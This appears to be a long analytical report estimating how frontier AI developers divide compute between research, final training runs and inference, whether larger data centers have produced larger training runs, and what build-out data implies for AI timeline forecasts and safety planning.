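Each developer divides its computing between inference and research, which includes training. Press reports based on investor documents put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for that year's share of research computing costs spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which raises research computing to $2 billion and the total for research and training to $5 billion. The documents dated from September 2024, so they included projections for the last few months of the year.

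By 2025 the split was about even.

| OpenAI's compute spending | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | $5.0 billion | About $8 billion | 1.6 times |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | About $8 billion | 4.5 times |
| Total | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.4 times |

Suppose a forecaster had known at the end of 2024 exactly how much OpenAI would spend on computing in 2025. If they had assumed that research's share of that spending would stay the same as in 2024, they would have predicted about $12 billion for research, nearly 50% more than OpenAI actually spent on it.

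Anthropic's split is different, with most of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published on October 26, 2026, the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. Compute and infrastructure expense for the half-year was $8.945 billion, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). Serving customers therefore cost Anthropic less than $3 billion in a half-year when its revenue was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year before.

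Accounting differences make the two companies' inference shares look more alike than they are. Anthropic pays for the computing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run its models for their own customers, so its inference share already includes that work. OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent work at Microsoft. Including it would raise OpenAI's 2025 inference share from 50% to as much as 60%, based on Epoch AI's range of estimates.

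The published estimates for DeepMind conflict. SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training at roughly 40% of Google's computing, and Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's total at 46%. Together, these figures would leave only about 6% to run Gemini for every user, including the AI answers in Google Search. That seems far too little, so either DeepMind's total was larger or its research share was smaller. Epoch AI's rough guess is about 1 million H100e for research, a little under two-thirds of DeepMind's total.

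These splits matter for interpreting large contracts, which don't reveal them. In an amended filing on November 2, Anthropic reported more than $895 billion of planned spending, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). If all of the $448 billion buys computing and a third of that goes to serving customers, about $299 billion is left for research. If inference grows to half, as it did at OpenAI, research gets $224 billion. The $75 billion difference is nearly twice what Anthropic now spends on all its computing in a year.

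Developers could answer this question by publishing how they divide their computing capacity between training and other uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measurements that would help the public follow AI development. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measurements inside the company. It expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down, so forecasters would need regular updates.

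### Final runs and the research behind them

Only a small part of research computing goes into the final training run of a released model. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu estimated how much research spending went to final runs at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese developers disclosed their research computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

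Their method has four steps.

1. Take the company's spending on research computing over about a year.
2. List the models it released in the same length of time, starting one quarter later, because a developer pays for the computing some months before a release.
3. Estimate the FLOP in each model's final run, and convert it to dollars using assumed utilization and rental prices.
4. Divide the cost of the final runs by the total research spending.

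Many of these inputs are uncertain, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute spending | Share going to final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
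| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI's result depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed it was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low values gives about $130 million and the high values about $1.2 billion. Values near the middle of each range give roughly $390 million, most of the $480 million total. The assumed number of chips came partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, so the estimate can't help test whether bigger data centers lead to bigger training runs.

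MiniMax's high share also depends on its Hailuo video models. Without them, the share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs from the calculation but couldn't remove the research behind them.

These percentages are shares of spending, and final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher. Chips sit idle more during research, while engineers fix bugs or wait for the next experiment, than during a well-prepared final run. If research achieved half the utilization of final runs, the 9.6% of spending that OpenAI put into final runs would account for about 17.5% of the FLOP used for research and final runs combined.

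The share of compute that goes to final training runs can be expected to vary between companies, because developers that are catching up can copy ideas that frontier developers had to test. They can read papers or train on the outputs of stronger models, which lets them spend more of their budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to use in training. Z.ai fits poorly, because its share is close to OpenAI's. With data from only three companies and wide error bars, the explanation is plausible but unproven. Still, applying OpenAI's share to a developer that is catching up could underestimate the compute used in its final runs by a factor of two.

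### From world capacity to a training run

Multiplying the three shares for OpenAI gives:

> 10.9% of world capacity × 50% for research × 9.6% for final runs = 0.52%

That equals about 84,000 H100e working on final runs all year. The calculation assumes that OpenAI's final runs took the same share of research spending in 2025 as in 2024, although inference had doubled its share of the total. It also assumes that a given share of spending corresponds to the same share of chips. Using MiniMax's 22.6% and the lower world total of 12 million H100e would raise the result to 1.6%. If final runs took only 5% of research spending, the result would be below 0.3%.

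The 84,000 figure is too high for 2025 as a whole because it uses OpenAI's December capacity. If capacity grew steadily from 386,000 H100e a year earlier, it would have averaged about 900,000 over the year, and final runs would have had the equivalent of 43,000 H100e. At the 35% utilization and 16-bit precision used for Abilene, those runs would have performed about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the year. This total is close to the estimate for Grok 4 alone, although it covers every model whose training OpenAI finished in 2025.

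Training is also more concentrated in time than an annual average suggests. OpenAI had roughly 200,000 H100e in mid-2024, judging from its totals at the start and end of that year. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, the GPT-4.5 run used between a fifth and a half of them for 3 to 5.5 months. At other times, the same chips were free for experiments or customers. A very large run can therefore account for a small share of a developer's annual compute, so forecasting the largest run requires knowing how many chips a developer can use together in a single run.

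### Why the split keeps changing

Most AI chips can both train models and run them, so a developer can shift capacity between the two without building anything. Anthropic has spent years developing what its filing calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that assigns work to chips. It covers Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, spread across several cloud companies (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). This flexibility is meant to cut costs and avoid dependence on one supplier, but it also makes it harder to infer what a given data center is used for.

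When Amazon or Google runs Claude for its own customers, Anthropic may not control the chips and so may be unable to switch them to research. Epoch AI estimates that this use accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. Anthropic also warns in its filing that its suppliers, which compete with it, could put their own needs first.

Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and serving users unclear, because it consists largely of generating outputs to be scored, which is the same kind of work as answering users. It also takes a large share of chip time because its utilization is low. Suppose a developer performs as many operations in reinforcement learning as in pre-training, but at 10% utilization instead of 35%. Reinforcement learning would then take 3.5 times as much chip time as pre-training, or 78% of the two stages' combined time.

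Synthetic data is also hard to classify. One model generates examples, solutions or conversations, and a later model learns from them. Denain and Wu count generating this data as research, outside the final training run, although the chips are running ordinary inference. A developer that replaced some reinforcement learning with synthetic data could therefore report less training compute while using its data centers in almost the same way.

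Demand for a company's products also affects how it splits computing between research and inference. At OpenAI, inference spending grew much faster than research spending between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year while its computing expense grew less than fourfold, and it still kept most of its computing for research. Both companies faced rapidly growing demand but had quite different splits, and a forecaster would have had little basis for predicting that difference.

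### Can outsiders recognize a training site?

A data center's internal network would be the most useful of the few clues to its intended use. In a large pre-training run, tens of thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, whereas a small group of chips can answer a user's question on its own. Very fast connections between buildings are therefore a sign that the owner wants to be able to train large models there. But outsiders can rarely see the cables, and a site with an excellent network can also serve users. Reinforcement learning makes the clue weaker still, because separate groups of chips can generate attempts at a task with little contact.

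Chip type is a weaker indicator of whether capacity will be used for training. Some chips are better suited to inference, and a data center full of them would be unlikely to host a large pre-training run. But the common types are used for both. OpenAI reported early training and inference on the first racks of Nvidia systems at Abilene. Amazon's Trainium is named after training, but Anthropic uses it as part of a shared pool managed by Anthropic's software.

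Location is also a weak guide to whether a site will be used for training. Training can happen wherever there is enough power, while responses reach users slightly faster from sites near large cities. But the extra delay hardly matters when a model works on an answer for several seconds or minutes, so remote sites such as Abilene, about 180 miles by road from Dallas, can handle inference as well.

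Knowing which company a site serves helps more, though mostly in estimating how much computing that company has. Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic, and at the end of 2025 the site held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e. That was about 40% of Anthropic's estimated total, but the figure doesn't show how Anthropic divided its computing between serving Claude's users and training future models.

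Direct statements from developers are the best hint of how much new capacity will go to training frontier models. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would train frontier models there. The cluster made up roughly 15% of Meta's AI computing capacity and was about six times as large as the 16,000 H100s used to train Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model that year. Such a statement gives forecasters a specific number of chips intended for frontier training, but it reflects only the company's plans at the time.

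### Colossus 1 changes hands

xAI trained Grok 3 at Colossus 1. In May 2026, about 15 months after releasing the model, it agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic, a competitor. The deal covered roughly 300,000 H100 equivalents at Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI.

Colossus 1 made up about half of xAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. Based on totals from that date, transferring it to Anthropic would leave xAI with 315,000 H100e and Anthropic with 1.49 million. Anthropic's lead would grow from about two to one to almost five to one with no new chips installed. But xAI was also expanding Colossus 2 toward 1.4 million H100e, so its total would not necessarily fall.

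A forecast for the five largest developers combined would still have held after the deal, because the chips moved from one of them to another, but a forecast for either company alone would have been wrong. It is also unclear from the rental how Anthropic uses the site. It could train a model there, or serve customers there and free up chips elsewhere for training, and the effect on its next model might be much the same.

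The deal's price makes it hard to estimate how much computing capacity Anthropic is getting. If the full $15 billion paid only for Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 per H100e-hour. Long contracts cost about $1.30–1.60 in August 2025, according to survey figures that Epoch AI cites. The real price is lower than $5.70 because the fee also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium. Dividing Anthropic's total spending by an ordinary rental price would overestimate its number of chips.

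The arrangement could also end quickly. The first agreement runs until May 2029, but either company can cancel it with 90 days' notice. Outsiders can typically watch a new site being built for more than a year before it opens, whereas xAI could regain Colossus 1 in three months without any change visible in satellite photographs.

So far the two companies have done the opposite. By October 2026 they had signed deals worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also rents capacity to Google, even though Google probably owns more AI computing capacity than any other company. Meta has signed contracts to rent capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and may start renting out some of its own chips.

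Anthropic wants to reduce its dependence on competitors through its Anthropic Direct program, in which partners provide and manage data centers and lease the computing capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic has signed agreements that total $125.2 billion in rent over five years. If these sites serve Anthropic alone, outsiders can more easily attribute their capacity to the right developer, but they will still have to estimate how much of it goes to training.

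## Have larger data centers been followed by larger training runs?

Until early 2025, data centers and training runs grew together. According to leaked data cited by Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips (roughly 8,000 H100e). Grok 3, released in February 2025, was trained at a site with at least 100,000 H100e and used about 22 times as much training compute as GPT-4. Training compute therefore grew about fivefold a year between the two releases.

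The largest data center has grown another sevenfold since then, but the largest known training run has not grown nearly as much. Developers now publish so little that outsiders may have missed a much larger run. But the available information about GPT-6 Astra suggests that training runs have in fact grown more slowly than data centers.

### The growth rates side by side

| Series | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Main evidence |
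|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | 1.7 times | 16 months | Recent years | Company accounts |
| Power of the largest site | 2.3 times | 10 months | Since mid-2024 | Satellite images and permits |
| New AI computing sold worldwide | 2.5 times | 9 months | Since 2024 | Chip makers' sales |
| Computing at the largest site | 3.3 times | 7 months | Since August 2024 | Site power and likely chip type |
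| OpenAI's computing | 4.1 times | 6 months | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | Power figures from OpenAI |
| Largest training runs | 5 times | 5 months | Since 2020 | Disclosures, hardware and benchmark scores |

The capital spending figures are the most reliable because they come from audited companies. OpenAI's series has only three points. It reported 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023, 0.6 for the end of 2024 and 1.9 for the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100 equivalents, and cautions elsewhere that such a short record can't support a stable trendline.

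The computing capacity of the largest data center has kept doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI calculated that rate in June 2026, partly from an estimate for Meta's Prometheus that it later cut by almost half. But growth from 100,000 H100e at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 1.475 million at Colossus 2 in late November 2026 still gives a doubling time of 6.9 months. Growth may be slower over the next year. At the same rate, the largest site would have about 4.8 million H100e by November 2027, but the largest that Epoch AI's June list projected for that date had 3.5 million.

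Growth in the world's new computing capacity has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold for the fivefold trend in training runs. This series matters most here, but it has the weakest recent data.

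### Where the training data thin out

In 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the newest from that spring. It rated only nine of the estimates as high-precision, and none of those nine models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Eight of the 33, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no compute estimate, but Epoch AI included them because their performance and their developers' resources made a smaller training run unlikely.

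For many of the others, Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Two methods give very different estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute. The benchmark method gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Denain and Wu's hardware assumptions give 1.1 to 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilization and 16-bit precision, which is 1.7 to 7.7 times as much. The hardware estimate is probably closer, because many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing for its size, and the benchmark method underestimates the compute of models that score poorly for their size.

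Only two models on the list, Grok 3 and (speculatively) Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI extrapolated that there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. That forecast may well be right, but nobody can count the models without disclosures.

The largest run with a published estimate is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is only 9% more than the 4.6 × 10^26 estimated for Grok 3, although xAI had doubled Colossus 1 to 200,000 H100e by the time Grok 3 came out. This difference is smaller than the likely error in either estimate, so it is unclear whether xAI's runs grew.

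### How training compute outgrew spending

Capital spending has grown by about 70% a year and training compute by about 400% a year. By rough estimates, four factors account for most of the difference.

| Factor | Multiplier per year |
|---|---|
| More money | 1.7 |
| More computing per dollar | 1.35 |
| A larger share for frontier developers | 1.33 |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 |
| All four multiplied | 4.3 |

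The multiplier for money and the growth rates behind the developers' share come from Epoch AI. OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold a year while the world's total grew threefold, so OpenAI's share grew by a factor of about 1.33 a year. The figures for hardware prices and run length come from Epoch AI's study of training times.

A fifth factor accounts for most of the remaining gap. Higher spending and cheaper computing would together have raised the amount of new AI computing by a factor of 2.3 in 2025, but it rose by a factor of 2.7, probably because the companies spent a larger share of their budgets on AI chips. Including that difference brings the product to 5.0. The inputs are too rough to expect such a close match, since they cover different periods and use OpenAI to represent all the frontier developers.

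Over a longer period, growth in spending explains much less of the growth in training compute. The combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose from about $100 billion in 2020 to $410 billion in 2025, or 33% a year. Together with cheaper computing and longer runs, that accounts for 2.5-fold growth in training compute a year. For training compute to grow fivefold a year, the share of this spending that went to the largest run also had to double every year, a 32-fold increase over five years.

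Such an increase was possible because the largest run of 2020 used a tiny part of the industry's hardware. A forecast based only on capital spending would have missed most of the growth in training compute during those years. Extending the fivefold trend could now overestimate future growth, because the largest run's share of the industry's hardware can't keep doubling indefinitely.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

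OpenAI's computing capacity more than quadrupled during 2025. That August it released GPT-5, which very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released in February. Earlier generations of GPT had each used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop mainly to more effective post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the new techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance.

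Suppose a model needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, it could perform as well with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, so the total would fall from $202 million to $22 million. OpenAI could use much less training compute and still release a better model.

OpenAI lacked the time, data and spare compute to apply the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to users, but Epoch AI doubts that this was the deciding factor, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a smaller one.

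Data centers were also a constraint. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and that tying up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible". OpenAI also had no single site that large. The largest one it was using in March 2025, according to Epoch AI's June 2026 list, was a Microsoft data center with about 150,000 H100e. This makes GPT-5 a weaker counterexample, because the sites for a much larger run were not ready even though OpenAI's total capacity was growing quickly.

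OpenAI's spending on research computing rose by about 60% in 2025. Growth in its computing was an accurate indicator of more research, but not of a larger final training run, which shrank.

GPT-5 was also less unusual than it appears when compared only with earlier GPT models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have produced a 56-fold increase. The trend is based on the models that used the most compute, and for much of that period those were not the models that performed best.

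### Did GPT-6 reverse the decline?

In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training compute couldn't remain a small fraction of pre-training compute for long. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, so if it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would reach 100% after eight months. After that, each further increase would take as much compute as scaling up the whole model, so more pre-training would again be worth considering. Epoch AI acknowledged that shortages of good training data or tasks could slow this growth.

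OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later and called it the product of its largest training run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no FLOP figure. "Largest" might refer to the number of chips rather than total compute, so the company's statement doesn't quite establish that this run used more compute than earlier ones.

Judging by the hardware, the prediction was right unless Astra's run was unusually short. The run used more than 100,000 GPUs at Abilene, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. Denain and Wu assume that GPT-4.5 used at most 100,000 H100s for 165 days. Astra's cluster could match that compute in 66 days at the same utilization, or in about 100 days if it spent half its time on reinforcement learning at 10% utilization.

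Continuing the old fivefold trend from Grok 3 would have required a training run of about 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. The table shows what 250,000 H100e could do at 35% utilization. These figures are outside estimates, except for the number of GPUs, which comes from OpenAI.

| Length of run | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
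| 7 months | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP |

Even the highest estimate is only slightly more than half the amount needed to match the trend. The 16-bit estimates imply that OpenAI's largest training run has grown by a factor of 2.7 to 3.5 a year since GPT-4, more slowly than the company's computing capacity grew in 2024 and 2025.

Two uncertainties could change this. OpenAI hasn't said whether Astra began from a newly pre-trained model. If it built on an earlier model trained elsewhere, a full count of its training compute should include that earlier run. According to Axios, OpenAI also told reporters that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. Running those models takes compute too, and there is no agreed rule for whether to include it in Astra's total.

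Claude Mythos and Gemini 4, both from 2026, are even harder to check because neither Anthropic nor Google is known to have disclosed a FLOP total or chip count. There is no usable outside estimate for Gemini 4, but one for Claude Mythos 5 puts its pre-training at around 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If that is right, the first pre-training run above 10^27 FLOP came before 2027, the earliest year Josh You foresaw when he spoke to Transformer in 2025. But the estimate depends partly on the hardware available in 2026, so using it as evidence that larger data centers led to larger runs would be circular.

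Sites have outgrown runs probably partly because developers use a bigger site to do more things at once. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site in December 2025 could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. A developer with that much capacity can run many medium-sized experiments at the same time, and after GPT-4.5 developers had good reason to test their methods before committing to one enormous run.

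### Training across several sites

Training can be split across sites, but this may slow it down. In pre-training, each group of chips works on different text and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change. The groups then have to combine their results before going much further. Inside a building, very fast cables carry these results. Links between cities carry less data and the signals take longer, so the chips may spend more time waiting.

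For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, sending one full set of updates over a 10-terabit-per-second link takes 1.6 seconds. If the chips combine their results after every 20 seconds of computing and sit idle during the transfer, they lose about 7% of their time. If they do so after every two seconds of computing, they lose almost half. Developers can reduce the loss by overlapping the transfer with other work or by combining results less often. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across data centers.

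The size of a developer's largest data center is an imperfect guide to the size of its largest training run. The developer may use only part of a giant site for a run, as OpenAI did with Astra, or may be able to join several smaller sites if it has no giant one.

Ranking developers by their largest site would be most misleading for Google, which it could badly underestimate. Google's largest operating site on Epoch AI's list in May 2026, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), compared with 690,000 at New Carlisle, probably the world's largest site at the time. But Google also had four data centers in and around Omaha and Lincoln, Nebraska, all within about 60 miles of each other, with a combined 510,000 H100e by June. Nothing in the list shows that Google trains one model across all four.

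A developer can also split the stages of training between sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, according to SemiAnalysis. An estimate based on only one of the sites would then miss part of the training compute.

A single site could support much larger training runs than today's. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would allow runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, assuming that a run lasts two to nine months. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would pass the lower figure in mid-2027 and the higher one in mid-2029. After that, only runs across several sites could keep up with the trend. Slower growth delays this by years.

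Forecasters can therefore use a developer's total computing capacity as a check on the size of its largest site. If both are growing, the developer could do a larger training run even without splitting it across distant sites. If only the total is growing, the forecast depends on how well the developer can connect its sites, which outsiders can rarely observe.

### The limit set by a rising share

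Frontier developers have been able to grow faster than the industry because they started with a small part of its hardware. If they grow fourfold a year and the world's stock threefold, their share after a number of years is:

> share = starting share × (4 ÷ 3)^years

The share doubles in 2.4 years, which Epoch AI rounds to two and a half. The five largest developers together had about 38% of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025. At these rates, they would have 80% by the middle of 2028 and all of it by the spring of 2029. Recommender systems, smaller developers and other users also need chips, so the five developers' growth has to slow before then.

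AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 supplement to a scenario about the arrival of very powerful AI, anticipated much of this concentration. It projected 100 million H100e worldwide by December 2027, with the largest two or three developers each holding 15–20%. OpenAI's share would rise from 11% to 19% by then if its compute kept growing a third faster than the world's. The projected total also looks reasonable, since 16 million H100e growing 2.5-fold a year would reach 100 million at the end of 2027.

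If growth is 2.5-fold for the world and fourfold for the developers, though, the five would reach 80% sooner, around the summer of 2027. Their growth may also be slowing. OpenAI expects its data centers to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI notes that 12 gigawatts at the end of that year would mean power was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. With more efficient chips, computing would still grow about 3.5-fold a year.

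The newest spending figures suggest that fast growth will continue for now. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, both well above the 70% growth in hyperscalers' capital spending. The developers can sustain these rates only while they take a growing share of what the hyperscalers build or someone else pays for additional data centers.

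Once the developers' share stops rising, their growth will depend on total industry spending. Epoch AI estimates that continued fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even as computing gets cheaper. The required increase seems closer to tripling, because hardware performance per dollar improves by only 30–35% a year, and four divided by 1.30–1.35 is about three. From $1 trillion in 2027, tripling would bring spending to $3 trillion in 2028 and $9 trillion in 2029, or roughly 8% of world output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

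Training runs would reach the nine-month limit on useful length at about the same time, around May 2027 on the current trend. Without longer runs or a rising share for the leading developers, the only factors left in the table are higher spending and cheaper computing, which together would increase training compute 2.3 times a year. If capital spending grew by 37%, as Fitzgerald's figure of $1 trillion for 2027 implies, instead of 70%, training compute would grow about 1.85 times a year.

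Even if annual spending stopped rising, the stock of chips would keep growing for several years, because each year's purchases would add to those already running. A developer could also devote a larger share of its computing to one run, and would have to do so to catch up with the old trend. Astra used about half of the capacity operating at Abilene when it was released, and a much smaller share of OpenAI's total capacity. According to PC Gamer, Nvidia's Jensen Huang has described plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for Astra's successor. A run on all of them would use four times as many chips as Astra's, without OpenAI taking more of the world's supply than it already plans to.

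## How should timeline forecasts and safety plans respond to the signal?

A timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing the work of the best human AI researchers. Forecasters have used data on chips, power and spending in these estimates for years. But in November 2026, one of the best-known forecasting groups moved its dates sharply forward for reasons mostly unrelated to those data.

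### From chips to dates

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the build-out central to his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He attributed AI progress to larger training clusters, more efficient algorithms, and changes that make a trained model more useful, such as access to tools. He extrapolated spending and power, and expected the largest cluster to reach about 1 gigawatt and a million H100e around 2026. Abilene and Colossus 2 had both passed a million H100e by November 2026, so this part of the essay has held up very well.

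A forecaster can predict the amount of AI computing fairly accurately and still misjudge the speed of AI progress. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its forecast of the world's AI computing still looks reasonable, but Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that figure to roughly 75%.

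*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to link compute growth to timeline forecasts. It builds on the time horizon measure from METR, a research group that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizons of leading models doubled about every seven months.

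1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments.
3. Time horizons and research compute both grew at steady exponential rates, so one must be proportional to the other:

> growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute

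If research compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, its logarithmic growth rate would halve, and time horizons would take 14 months to double instead of seven.

To check the first step, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between models and benchmarks. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they don't consider the test decisive.

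OpenAI's own spending projections show growth slowing from about 2028. Under those projections, the formula predicts that AI will be able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown.

By design, the model excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware. It treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, so AI systems that do research can't speed up algorithmic progress in the model.

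A year later, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, concluded that AI was already speeding up research. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of their 2025 scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI.

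Before that, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. Their previous update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), had tied its estimates to revenue and to how much AI speeds up programmers. Meanwhile, by Fitzgerald's count, the combined 2026 capex guidance of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft barely changed, from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion in October, so anyone watching only capital spending would have had no reason to change their forecast.

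This is a good argument for giving capex little weight in forecasts for the next year or so. The chips for that period are already running or on order, and news from inside the developers is far more informative. Capex deserves more weight in forecasts for 2028 and beyond. The November update rests mainly on one estimate for one company, and at the bottom of METR's range the acceleration would be slight. If the acceleration fades, or if experiments need more and more chips, much of the pace of AI progress will again depend on how fast computing power grows.

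### What the signal is good for

The best argument for using build-out data is that it gives more warning than almost anything else. Workers were clearing land at Abilene 23 months before GPT-5.5 came out, and a campus of that size is very hard to hide. Spending has also been fairly predictable. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that hyperscalers would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

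The main objection is that better algorithms raise capability without any new buildings. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. At that rate, matching a training run that used 100,000 chips one year would take about 29,000 the next. A government that watched only for record-breaking sites could miss a dangerous model trained at an ordinary one.

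Larger runs also don't reliably bring sudden jumps. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that several developers had already done training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Progress had sped up, with time horizons doubling about every 135 days compared with 185 in 2024, but he saw no very large jumps. Outsiders still can't see how a developer divides its chips between training and other uses, so any estimate of the next run is rough.

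In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capability. If so, planners should focus less on predicting when the next model will arrive and more on making society resilient. This argument is persuasive for effects that depend on wide adoption, such as changes in employment, but less so for harms that someone could cause by misusing a single model, such as a cyberattack, because those don't require organizations to change first.

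### A ceiling without a floor

Installed capacity limits how large a training run can be, but a developer can always train something smaller. This makes build-out data much better at ruling out large runs than at predicting them.

A training run of 10^29 FLOP, about 200 times the estimate for Grok 4, would need about 6 million H100 equivalents running for nine months with 8-bit numbers and 35% utilization. The largest site that Epoch AI's June list projected for November 2027 had 3.5 million. A planner can therefore be fairly confident that nobody will finish such a run at a single site in 2027, even under generous assumptions.

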